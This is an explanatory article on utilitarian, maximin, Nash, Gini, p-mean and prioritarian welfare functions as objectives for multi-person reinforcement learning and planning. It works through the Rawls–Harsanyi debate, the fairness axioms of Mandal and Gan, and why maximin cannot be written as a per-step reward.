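# Maximin, utilitarian and other consequentialist objectives in reinforcement learning and planning

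## What is an agent told to maximise under each theory?

Reinforcement learning and planning are branches of artificial intelligence that deal with sequences of decisions. A designer writes a numerical objective, and a program searches for the way of acting that scores highest on it. A planner starts with a model of how the world responds to its actions, while a reinforcement learner has to discover this by trial. A single running score may be enough when only one person's interests are at stake, but most useful systems affect more than one person, so someone has to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. A utilitarian objective is the sum of everyone's welfare, while a maximin objective is the welfare of whoever ends up worst off. Philosophers and economists have worked out several other rules, and nearly all of them can be written as a formula that a program can try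 to maximise.

### The agent's problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ (gamma) of at least 0 and less than 1. For example, in software that dispatches delivery vans, a state records where the vans are and which parcels are waiting, and an action sends a van somewhere. The transition probabilities account for traffic and new orders, and the reward might be one point for each parcel delivered. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier history does not help predict what happens next.

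A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and it may be deterministic (always take action A in this state) or stochastic (take action A in this state with probability 0.7). Policies can also depend on the time or on what has happened so far.

Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Their discounted sum is the return:

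r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a parcel delivered ten steps later counts for about 0.35 of a parcel delivered now, and a firm that delivers one parcel at every step forever has a return of 10 instead of infinity. Designers usually leave the discount out when a run has a fixed end. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

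Because the return is a sum, the value of a state equals the reward expected from the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and most standard algorithms work by applying it repeatedly. With a single reward and additive returns, there is always an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so the agent never needs to remember the past or choose actions at random. The Bellman equation and the guarantee of such a policy may not hold when the objective includes several people.

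### A reward for each person

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical delivery firm whose agent maximises completed deliveries. Deliveries increase, but service gets much worse in some places because the agent can collect more reward in tight clusters of easy addresses. After complaints, the engineers raise the reward for the neglected places, and other places are then underserved.

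Fan and colleagues keep customers' rewards separate at the start instead of combining them into one number. Each step produces a list of rewards with one entry per customer, so each customer has their own return. The rest of the model is unchanged. Engineers call the result a multi-objective Markov decision process, and they first used it for problems where the entries were typically a single designer's goals, such as travel time and fuel. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards*, point out that the entries can equally stand for the utilities of individual people. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but a trade-off between people needs a different justification from a trade-off between one designer's goals.

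Knowing each person's return under two policies is often not enough to tell which is better. If one policy gives everybody at least as much as the other and gives somebody more, it Pareto-dominates the other, and few would dispute that it is better. But in an example from Fan and colleagues, one policy yields 10 to the first person and 0 to the second, while another yields 4 to each, so neither dominates. To choose between them, the agent needs a welfare function, a formula W that takes the list of individual utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ and returns one number. (The engineering literature calls any such formula a scalarisation function, whether or not the quantities it combines concern people.) These models define a person's utility as that person's return. This is a large assumption, because it treats the rewards as a faithful measure of how well each person fares, on scales that can be compared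 between people.

### Consequences, welfare and the formula

An objective of the form "maximise W of everyone's utilities" rests on several moral commitments, and a person can accept some and reject others.

Consequentialism is the broadest of these theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it as the view that moral properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. This definition doesn't specify which consequences are good. The encyclopedia gives the absurd example of a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. That theory is consequentialist because rightness depends only on outcomes. A Markov decision process could likewise have a reward function that counts goats.

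A designer can use this model without adopting consequentialism, because the reward may depend on the action as well as the state. For example, the designer could subtract 100 points whenever the agent breaks a promise, regardless of the consequences. But the agent would still maximise reward, so it would break one promise today if that saved it from breaking several tomorrow. Many people who believe in keeping promises would say that this misses the point of a promise.

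Welfarism, as Sen describes it in *Equality of What?* (1979), is the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities in it. For a welfarist, two runs that end with the same list of utilities are equally good, even if the agent lied to reach that result in one of them. A consequentialist can reject welfarism, for instance by counting knowledge, beauty or respect for rights as good apart from their effect on anyone's welfare. Welfarists also disagree about what utility is. Some say it is pleasure and the absence of pain, others say it is the satisfaction of preferences, and a list of rewards can't settle the question because it contains only numbers.

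Welfarism leaves the choice of W open. Sen treats the utilitarian sum and the utility of the worst-off person as two special cases of welfarism, and adds that one may use some other function of the utilities. *Types of Utilitarianism*, an online introduction, lists four defining elements of utilitarian theories: consequentialism, welfarism, impartiality and aggregationism. All the rules below are consequentialist and welfarist. They are also impartial, at least in the sense that swapping two people's names doesn't change the verdict. They differ in how they aggregate many utilities into one judgement.

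### The formulas

The utilitarian objective is the sum:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Dividing total utility by the number of people, n, gives the average, which ranks policies the same way if n is fixed. If the agent's choices affect how many people there are, the total and the average can rank policies differently. For example, twenty people at utility 3 have a higher total than ten people at utility 5 (60 versus 50) but a lower average. Siddique and colleagues assume a fixed set of users, as work in this field generally does.

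Maximin takes the lowest entry and ignores the rest:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Machine learning papers often call this the egalitarian or max-min objective and credit it to the political philosopher John Rawls. Sen remarked in 1979 that everyone attributed the criterion to Rawls except Rawls himself, who measured advantage by "social primary goods" (things like income and opportunities), not utility. Rawls was also not a consequentialist. The formula is now used independently of his theory, and citing him does not by itself justify it.

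Maximin considers only the worst-off person's utility, so it ranks (1, 1) and (1, 2) equally. Leximin repairs this by breaking ties. It compares the worst-off person under each option, then, if they tie, the second worst-off, and so on, regardless of who occupies each position. It therefore ranks (1, 2) above (1, 1). Strictly speaking, leximin is a ranking and not a welfare function, because no formula that returns a single number can reproduce it over every possible list of real-valued utilities, although one can when the number of options is finite.

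Nash welfare multiplies:

W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

Taking the nth root turns the product into the geometric mean without changing the ranking. The name comes from John Nash's solution to the problem of two bargainers dividing a gain. Maximising the logarithm of the product is equivalent, and network engineers call this proportional fairness. As Fan and colleagues note, multiplying one person's utilities by a constant does not change the Nash ranking. But the ranking does depend on where zero is set, and the rule makes no sense for negative utilities. Two people at −2 and −3 have a product of 6, so they would rank above two people at 1 each, whose product is 1.

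Generalised Gini welfare first sorts the utilities from lowest to highest. Writing u₍₁₎ for the lowest, u₍₂₎ for the next and so on, it is

W = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎

where the weights are positive, add up to 1, and get smaller as the list goes up. The decreasing weights ensure that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the score, provided the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. Economists call this requirement the Pigou–Dalton principle. Siddique and colleagues adopt the function partly because it is so general. As the weights approach equality it becomes the utilitarian average, and as the first weight approaches 1 it becomes maximin. If each weight is enormously larger than the next, it ranks as leximin does.

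The p-mean is another family, with a single dial, p:

W = ((1/n)(u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p))^(1/p)

At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, so the objective is utilitarian. As p falls towards 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Below p = 1, utilities cannot be negative, and when p is 0 or less, any zero utility has to be handled as a limit. Fan and colleagues put the factor 1/n outside the bracket. For a given p and a fixed number of people, this changes the scores but not the ranking. They also describe the limit at minus infinity as leximin, not maximin. There is a case for both descriptions, because the formula's value converges to the lowest utility, but for any two particular lists of positive utilities, a sufficiently negative p ranks them as leximin does.

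Prioritarianism is the philosophers' name for the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. As an objective it adds up a transformed version of each utility:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

where g is increasing and concave, meaning that it climbs ever more slowly. The square root is one example. With the logarithm as g, the ranking is that of Nash welfare, and every p-mean with a finite p below 1 also ranks policies as some prioritarian sum does. Generalised Gini welfare works on a different principle. For a prioritarian, the weight on helping somebody at utility 5 depends on the number 5 alone. Under the Gini formula that person gets the largest weight if everyone else is above 5 and the smallest if everyone else is below, so the claim of one person depends on how the others are doing.

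### One choice under every rule

A small example shows how much these formulas differ. It has one state and three actions, which yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Roijers and colleagues adapted it from a 1982 paper by White to make a point about repeated decisions, and their two numbers are values for two objectives. Here the numbers are utilities for two people, Ana and Ben, who share a shopping assistant. The assistant can buy a dessert that Ana loves and Ben cannot eat, one that Ben loves and Ana cannot eat, or a plain cake that both find passable. It buys once, and the result is certain.

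| Rule | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 3 | 3 | 2 | (3, 0) or (0, 3) |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Leximin (sorted list) | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 1, then 1 | (1, 1) |
| Nash welfare (product) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | (3, 0) or (0, 3) |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | (1, 1) |
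| p-mean, p = 0.8 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1 | (3, 0) or (0, 3) |
| p-mean, p = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Prioritarian sum of square roots | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2 | (1, 1) |

The utilitarian assistant buys one person's favourite and is indifferent to whose it is. Under maximin, leximin or Nash welfare, it buys the plain cake. Under the two adjustable families, the choice depends on the parameter. Generalised Gini welfare switches to the plain cake when the weight on the worse-off person exceeds two thirds, and the p-mean switches when p drops below about 0.63. The instruction "use a fair welfare function" is therefore too vague to determine the purchase. A designer who puts a weight of 0.6 on the worse-off person has built in a preference for equality, but the assistant still buys the same thing as a utilitarian one.

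Every rule in the table ranks (3, 0) and (0, 3) equally because the rules are impartial, so the assistant needs a tie-break from outside the formula. Tossing a coin or taking turns, the natural suggestions, would change the problem, because the assistant would then have to score more than a single certain outcome.

The Nash row deserves some suspicion because its preference for the cake depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Adding 1 to every number in the example, as if both people had started the evening slightly happier, makes all three products 4. Adding 2 instead makes the unequal purchases win by 10 to 9. Neither change affects what the sum or maximin recommends. On the other hand, if Ben's numbers come on a scale ten times as large as Ana's, so that the options are (3, 0), (0, 30) and (1, 10), the sum clearly favours Ben's favourite, while the Nash assistant still buys the cake.

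### Three things called maximin

The word "maximin" is also used where people's relative positions are not at issue. In decision theory, it is a cautious rule for choosing under uncertainty, by which an agent takes the action whose worst possible outcome is best. Worst-case planning applies that rule to whole policies. In multi-objective work, the minimum can be taken over one designer's goals. Roijers and colleagues, for example, discuss a scalarisation function that returns the smaller of two objective values.

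The same three pairs of numbers fit each meaning. They could be what Ana and Ben get from a dessert, what one traveller gets from a vehicle in dry weather and in rain, or how one car scores on speed and on comfort. The calculation gives (1, 1) in each case, but the reasons for choosing it differ. The traveller may never get the 0, and avoids it out of prudence. For the car, accepting the 0 means trading one of the owner's wishes against another. With the desserts, Ben certainly gets the 0 and Ana gets the 3, so the question is whether her gain can justify what he goes without, which an argument for caution about the weather does not settle.

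The meanings of "maximin" can also lead to different choices in the same problem. Suppose one plan gives Ana 4 and Ben 0 if it stays dry, and the reverse if it rains, while another gives each of them 1 either way. A planner that maximises the total in the worst weather chooses the first plan, by 4 to 2. But that plan always leaves one person with nothing, so a planner that looks at the worst-off person in each kind of weather chooses the second. From here on, "maximin" without a qualifier refers to the worst-off person.

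## Why do the rules disagree, and what argues for each?

Suppose an agent can follow one of two policies. The first gives one person a utility of 1 and another person 9, while the second gives both of them 4. A utilitarian agent chooses the first because its total utility is higher (10 versus 8), and a maximin agent chooses the second because the worse-off person gets more (4 versus 1). They disagree over whether a gain of 3 for the worse-off person justifies a loss of 5 for the other. Better forecasts wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the outcomes are already certain.

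### The price of a gain

The adjustable rules set how much a gain to the worse-off person counts against a loss to the better-off one. Under two-person generalised Gini welfare with weight w on the lower utility, (1, 9) scores w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 8w, and (4, 4) scores 4. The scores are equal at w = 5/8, where a unit for the worse-off person counts 5/3 times as much as a unit for the better-off one, so the worse-off person's gain of 3 balances the better-off person's loss of 5.

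The p-mean switches at p = 1/2, where (1, 9) scores ((1 + 3)/2)² = 4. Here the trade-off between people's gains depends on how well off they are, because a small gain to someone at utility u counts in proportion to u^(p−1). With p = 1/2, a small gain counts three times as much for a person at 1 as for a person at 9. The ratio is nine under Nash welfare (p = 0) and 81 at p = −1.

Somebody has to decide how much one person should give up for another before p can be set. An engineer can't tune p like a learning rate, by trying a few values and keeping whatever works, because what counts as working depends on that decision. Moving p from 0.6 to 0.4 reverses the choice between (1, 9) and (4, 4), and nobody could determine by measurement which setting is correct.

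The rules agree more when a transfer loses nothing. Moving 3 units from the second person to the first turns (1, 9) into (4, 6). The Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours such transfers to the worse-off, counts this as an improvement. Leaving aside cases with zero utilities, Nash welfare, the p-means below 1 and Gini welfare all satisfy the principle. The sum ranks the two outcomes equally, since the total is 10 either way. The principle doesn't rank (1, 9) against (4, 4), because 2 of the 5 units taken from the second person are lost.

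Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, gets from Gini welfare to maximin by requiring that a transfer to a worse-off person count as an improvement, however little of what is taken reaches them. Strictly, leximin is the rule that always meets this requirement, because maximin is indifferent to a transfer between two people who are both better off than the worst-off person. Both rules prefer (2, 10) to (1, 1,000,000).

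### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999; first edition 1971) imagines people who must agree on principles for their society's main institutions without knowing who they will be. In this "original position", a "veil of ignorance" hides their class, talents, aims and even their attitude to risk. Each wants to do as well as possible, but nobody can design the rules to favour themselves.

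Rawls first argues from equality. Nobody behind the veil of ignorance can expect more than an equal share or has a reason to accept less, so the parties begin with an equal division. Because they aren't envious, they accept an inequality that leaves everyone better off, such as higher pay that covers the cost of training. Since they started from equality, those who gain least have a kind of veto. The result is the difference principle, which allows inequalities in income and authority only if they benefit the least advantaged. This principle ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

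He then compares the choice to a decision under uncertainty. His principles, he says, are the ones a person would choose for a society in which an enemy was going to assign them their place. The parties know that there is no such enemy, and Rawls grants that maximin is usually a poor guide to uncertain choices. He thinks it becomes reasonable under three conditions:

- The chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
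- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The alternatives include outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls argues that the original position meets all three conditions for using maximin to a high degree. The veil of ignorance removes the basis for estimating probabilities. His principles secure basic liberties and a satisfactory standard of living, so people have little reason to gamble for more. Utilitarian principles might in some circumstances justify serfdom or other serious losses of liberty.

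The list (1, 9) contains too little information to tell whether these conditions hold. If 1 stands for serfdom, 4 for a secure and free life, and 9 for a free life with luxuries, then (4, 4) looks like the sensible choice. If the numbers are minutes saved on a journey to work, the second and third conditions fail and Rawls's argument doesn't support maximin. But a program that maximises the minimum chooses (4, 4) in both cases, because its formula doesn't include the conditions.

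Rawls himself raises the most obvious objection to maximin. Suppose one option yields either 0 or n, and another yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second, even when n is a million and the guaranteed amount is a millionth. Rawls agrees that at some point this becomes irrational. The same problem arises between people when a billion dollars for the better-off depends on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replies that real societies don't face such choices if they already have equal liberties and open opportunities, because those institutions keep the gaps from growing so large. A planning program lacks this protection because its options are whatever the designer's model contains, and these may well include trading a penny for the worst-off against a billion dollars for the better-off.

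Rawls later tried to defend maximin without assuming that people are cautious. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) says that maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and sets out to defend the first without relying on the second. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, examines Rawls's last version of the defence, which appeals to reciprocity and measures everyone's gains relative to an equal division of income and wealth. Measuring gains relative to the present distribution would carry past injustices forward, because they affect what each person can bargain for.

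On this view, if (4, 4) is the equal division, a move to (5, 9) benefits both people, while a move to (1, 9) makes one worse off for the other's gain. This distinction doesn't depend on risk aversion. However, (6, 7) also benefits both people, and maximin prefers it to (5, 9), so the argument still needs a reason to choose between them by the smaller gain. It also needs a fair starting point, whereas the maximin formula ranks outcomes regardless of where anyone started.

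### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s to reach the opposite conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, restates it in a review of Rawls's book. On his account, people judge morally between two social systems when they choose as if they had the same chance, 1/n, of being each of the n members. A rational person facing such a gamble maximises expected utility, which here is

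(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ

This is the average, so (1, 9) is worth 5 and beats (4, 4).

Harsanyi's utilities already take caution into account, which answers the natural objection that people would be more careful than this with their whole lives at stake. They are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which an observer derives from a person's choices between gambles. If Ana is indifferent between a certain outcome and a coin toss between two others, the certain outcome has a utility halfway between theirs. So if three outcomes have utilities 1, 4 and 9 for Ana, she would rather toss a coin between the first and the last than have the middle one for certain. If she is too cautious to accept that toss, the middle outcome must have a higher utility relative to the other two.

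The same figures lead to a different choice if they are incomes. If everyone's utility is the logarithm of their income, someone with an equal chance of being either person prefers incomes of (4, 4) to (1, 9), since the geometric means are 4 and 3. This person ranks societies by the Nash welfare of incomes while being strictly utilitarian about utilities. Rawls similarly concedes that if people behind the veil are averse enough to risk, average utilitarianism may come so close to the difference principle on economic questions that he would prefer his principle for its simplicity. A designer who adds up dollars or delivered parcels may therefore be further from Harsanyi's view than one who applies a concave formula to them.

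Rawls objects that nothing in the original position supports equal chances. They rest only on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence about them. He thinks the parties need a firmer basis for such an important choice, which they must also be able to justify to their descendants. Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid assigning probabilities, at least implicitly. Following maximin means acting as if one were certain, or nearly certain, to be the worst-off person, which he considers much harder to defend than giving each position a probability of 1/n. He adds that maximin would give every descendant except the worst-off grounds to complain.

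In a footnote, Harsanyi also reads the equal chances as a way of giving every person's interests the same weight. This avoids the dispute about evidence. But if they aren't real chances, it is less clear why a rule for gambling should decide the question. A person who accepts a gamble risks a loss for their own possible gain, whereas in (1, 9) one person has the loss and another has the gain. Rawls has a related doubt. An ordinary gambler values every prize by one set of aims, but someone who might turn out to be anyone has to value each life by the aims of the person living it. Rawls questions whether an average of such values is anyone's expectation.

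Cousins recasts the original position as a game in which a Daemon designs a world and an Angel decides whose life the Daemon will have in it. If the Angel can choose freely, it picks the worst-off person, so the Daemon does best by maximising the minimum. If the Angel must give the Daemon an equal chance of being each person, the Daemon maximises the average. Between these extremes, an Angel who can put a chance of at most 5/8 on either of two people makes the Daemon indifferent between (1, 9) and (4, 4). The ranking of these two outcomes under two-person Gini welfare also switches at 5/8. Cousins shows that weakened versions of the game produce both Gini welfare and the p-means.

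### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other argument needs no veil. It appears in his 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, and later economists have restated it many times. In its usual form it has three premises about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, using some utility function uᵢ.
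2. A moral observer also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using some function W.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

It follows that W must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

For the proof, we describe each lottery by the list v of expected utilities it gives the n people. By the third premise, two lotteries with the same list are equally good, so the observer's score depends only on the list, and we can write it as F(v).

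Now take two lotteries with lists v and v′, and form a new one that leads to the first with probability t and to the second otherwise. By the first premise, the new list is tv + (1 − t)v′. By the second, the observer's score for it is the same mixture of the two original scores:

F(tv + (1 − t)v′) = tF(v) + (1 − t)F(v′)

Any mixture of achievable lists is also achievable, so the achievable lists form a convex set. If a function on a convex set values every mixture of lists at the weighted average of their separate values, it is a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant.

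These premises don't determine the weights. If the observer also prefers any lottery that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, all the weights can be positive, but they can still differ. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, an online essay, compares the result to an election in which everyone has a vote but some votes count for more. Equal weights require a further assumption and a common scale for everyone's utility. However, the essay notes that Harsanyi thought no additional ethical assumption was needed, because a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone would weight everybody equally.

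Maximin violates one of the premises. Consider a fair coin toss between (1, 9) and (9, 1). Each person expects 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain (5, 5). An observer who scores each result by its minimum and then averages gives the toss 1 and the certain result 5, which breaks the third premise. An observer who instead takes the minimum of the two expected utilities gives the toss 5, but this ranks the toss above both of its results, which no ranking by expected utility allows. The economist Peter Diamond thought the second premise should be dropped, since tossing a coin can be fairer than simply choosing a winner.

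Rawls and Harsanyi also disagree about what the utilities in the theorem measure. Rawls objects that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities reflect attitudes to gambling, which he considers morally unimportant. Harsanyi replies that they measure how much people want things. On his account, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 does so because they attach unusual importance to getting the larger sum. But the theorem can't establish that these utilities measure welfare. If a person's welfare were the square of their utility, the sum of utilities would be the sum of the square roots of welfare, which is a prioritarian rule. So the theorem supports adding up the utilities that represent people's choices under risk, but it supports utilitarianism only for someone who accepts that those utilities measure welfare.

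### The antibiotic

In his review, Harsanyi also argues against maximin with examples, some of which concern a single person's decisions. Someone who followed maximin would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash, however unlikely that was. Rawls can accept this, since he never recommended the rule for everyday choices.

The examples with several people are harder for him. In one, a doctor has two patients critically ill with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy. Patient B has terminal cancer, and the drug would give him a few more months. Harsanyi claims that the drug would go to B under the difference principle, because B is less fortunate, but to A under both utilitarianism and common sense.

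This verdict depends on how utility is measured. If utility is the time each patient has left, and the untreated patient dies at once, then one patient gets zero under either choice. Maximin is indifferent, and leximin favors treating A. Harsanyi's argument requires B to be worse off than A whichever patient the doctor treats. Suppose instead that utilities cover whole lives, and that treating A gives A 90 and B 40, while treating B gives A 50 and B 41. Maximin now favors treating B, although A loses 40 units and B gains only 1.

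Most of the rules between maximin and utilitarianism also favour treating A. Nash welfare is higher if A is treated, by 3,600 to 2,050. So is Gini welfare, unless the weight on the worse-off patient is above 40/41, and so is the p-mean, unless p is below about −7.8. Someone who preferred (4, 4) to (1, 9) can therefore still think that maximin gives a badly wrong answer in the antibiotic case.

Rawls replied in his 1974 paper that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle", and that he hadn't meant it for a doctor's treatment of patients. In a postscript to the review, Harsanyi extends the example to a whole country, which also has to decide whether scarce medical staff should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. That choice affects hundreds of thousands of people. If macro and micro differ in size, the rejoinder succeeds, since it is hard to see why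 moral principles should change at a particular number of people. But Rawls meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, and a hospital's priorities may fall outside those however many patients it has.

### Between the sum and the minimum

The antibiotic example illustrates a general objection to maximin, that it ignores what happens to anyone above the worst-off person, however many they are and however much they lose. The objection to the sum is that it gives that person no special weight. Cousins describes utilitarian and egalitarian welfare as opposite ends of a spectrum, with prioritarian views between them.

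A prioritarian who uses logarithms chooses (4, 4) over (1, 9) and also treats patient A, which matches what many people would say about both cases. But the principle that benefits to the worse-off matter more doesn't determine how much more, so any particular curve is hard to defend against a slightly steeper or flatter one. And because each person's claim has limited weight, enough small gains can outweigh a serious loss, which some people may have turned to prioritarianism to prevent. With logarithms, halving one person's utility is justified once 70 others gain 1 per cent each.

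Prioritarianism also faces a difficulty when only one person is involved. Suppose Ana can have 4 for certain or toss a coin for 1 or 9, and these numbers are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, so she prefers the toss, which averages 5. A prioritarian planner that takes the logarithm of each result and then averages will choose 4 for her. The planner overrules her preference about her own life, though nobody else has a claim that could justify doing so.

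The philosopher Richard Arneson calls the dispute between Rawls and the utilitarians a standoff. In *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, he finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but adds that the utilitarian sum is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise.

### Four axioms for a fair agent

Another way to choose a function is to write down conditions that any acceptable one should meet and see what remains. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an agent that serves several people, each with their own reward function, over runs of fixed length. They define each person's utility under a policy as their expected return, and they propose four axioms:

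- Pareto optimality: a policy that Pareto-dominates another scores higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio, for each person, between their utilities under the two.
- Anonymity: swapping people's reward functions doesn't change a policy's score.
- Continuity: if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two has exactly the same score as it does. (The mixture averages how often the agent takes each action in each state.)

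Maximin fails the Pareto axiom because it ranks (1, 1) and (1, 2) equally. It also fails the independence axiom, which Mandal and Gan show with two policies that affect two people. Policy A gives them average rewards per step of (0.5, 0.5), and policy B gives (0.75, 0.375), so maximin prefers A. If all of the second person's rewards are multiplied by 4, A gives (0.5, 2) and B gives (0.75, 1.5), so maximin prefers B, even though the ratio between the two policies is unchanged for each person.

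| Rule | Original rewards | Second person's rewards × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | B, by 1.125 to 1 | A, by 2.5 to 2.25 |
| Maximin | A, by 0.5 to 0.375 | B, by 0.75 to 0.5 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | B, by 0.525 to 0.5 | A, by 1.1 to 1.05 |
| Nash welfare | B, by 0.281 to 0.25 | B, by 1.125 to 1 |

Only Nash welfare gives the same choice both times. Gini welfare with positive, strictly decreasing weights satisfies the other three axioms but fails independence, and Mandal and Gan give a counterexample for every such set of weights. They dismiss the plain sum in a single line for violating basic axioms, but it violates only independence.

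Their main theorem is that, if every state offers at least four actions, any measure that satisfies all four axioms ranks policies exactly as Nash welfare does. Comparing (1, 9) with (4, 4) shows why. By anonymity, (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally good. Moving from (3, 1) to (1, 3) divides the first person's utility by 3 and multiplies the second person's by 3. Moving from (3, 3) to (1, 9) makes the same changes, so by independence (3, 3) and (1, 9) are also equally good. Since (4, 4) is better than (3, 3) for both people, it must also rank above (1, 9). The same steps show that any pair of positive utilities is as good as giving both people the pair's geometric mean. For larger groups, the published proof uses the axioms to construct a ranking of lists of utilities, then applies an older theorem to show that this ranking must order the lists by the product of their utilities.

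That result depends almost entirely on the independence axiom. Ordinarily, independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. Every formula here satisfies this, because each scores a policy independently of the others. Mandal and Gan's version also requires that only ratios matter, which already favours a rule that multiplies.

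Under these axioms, going from (1, 100) to (2, 50) is neither better nor worse, because it doubles one person's utility and halves the other's, even though one person gains 1 and the other loses 50. That may be acceptable if utilities have no common unit, because multiplying one person's figures by 4 then changes nothing real. But if gains and losses can be compared between people, treating the two outcomes as equally good discards information that both utilitarians and prioritarians consider important. Comparing ratios also requires a meaningful zero for each person, as the Nash product does. So the theorem gives a reason to use Nash welfare only to someone who already thinks that proportional changes are what matter.

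Mandal and Gan also prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on accepting the axioms. If some policy gives everyone positive utility, the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives each of the n people at least 1/n of the utility they would get under the maximin policy. The Nash optimum maximizes the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities. It follows that if we divide each person's utility under any other policy by their utility at the optimum, the ratios add up to at most n. No ratio is negative, so none exceeds n. The same proof works for any policy, so each person also gets at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy that is best for them alone.

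The bound can't be improved. Suppose one action gives two people utilities of (0.0001, 1) and another gives (0.01, 0.01). The maximin agent always takes the second action. The Nash agent takes each action half the time, which cuts the first person's utility from 0.01 to about 0.005 and raises the second person's from 0.01 to about 0.5. The worse-off person gets about half of what maximin would provide, which is the least the bound allows with two people. With a million users, the guarantee falls to a millionth of what maximin would provide.

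## Can each rule be written as a single reward?

Most reinforcement learning software takes a scalar Markovian reward, which is a single number at each step that depends only on the current state and action. If a designer can write a welfare function as such a reward, standard algorithms can do the rest. The utilitarian sum can be written this way if everyone's rewards have the same discount factor, but maximin, Nash welfare and most of the other rules usually can't.

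### Why the sum fits

Suppose that action a in state s gives person i a reward of Rᵢ(s, a). The designer adds up these rewards at each step:

R(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + R₂(s, a) + … + Rₙ(s, a)

Over a whole run, the agent's return is then the sum of everyone's returns, just as the grand total of a table is the same whether one adds up the rows first or the columns. Chance makes no difference, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. If Jᵢ(π) stands for person i's expected return under policy π, the agent maximises

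J(π) = J₁(π) + J₂(π) + … + Jₙ(π)

The utilitarian objective is an ordinary single-reward problem, so the Bellman equation holds and some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. The designer can give people different fixed weights by multiplying each person's rewards by a constant.

### The lowest reward at each step

The corresponding reward for maximin would be the lowest of the individual rewards at each step. This fails even in the dessert example if the assistant shops twice and both purchases count equally. Ana's favourite gives rewards of (3, 0), Ben's favourite (0, 3) and the plain cake (1, 1).

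| Two purchases | Totals for Ana and Ben | Sum of the lowest rewards at each step | Lower of the two totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's favourite twice | (6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Ana's favourite and the cake | (4, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| The cake twice | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| One favourite each | (3, 3) | 0 | 3 |

An assistant that maximises the third column buys the cake both times, and each person ends up with 2. If it alternated between their favourites, each would end up with 3. So this reward selects a policy that is worse for both people than the maximin policy. It protects whoever does badly on the day, even though a bad day does Ben no harm overall if the next purchase makes up for it.

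Choosing a different reward can't fix this. Let a and b be the rewards for buying Ana's favourite and Ben's. Ranking one of each above Ana's favourite twice requires a + b > 2a, so b must be larger than a. Ranking one of each above Ben's favourite twice requires a + b > 2b, so a must be larger than b, which contradicts the first condition.

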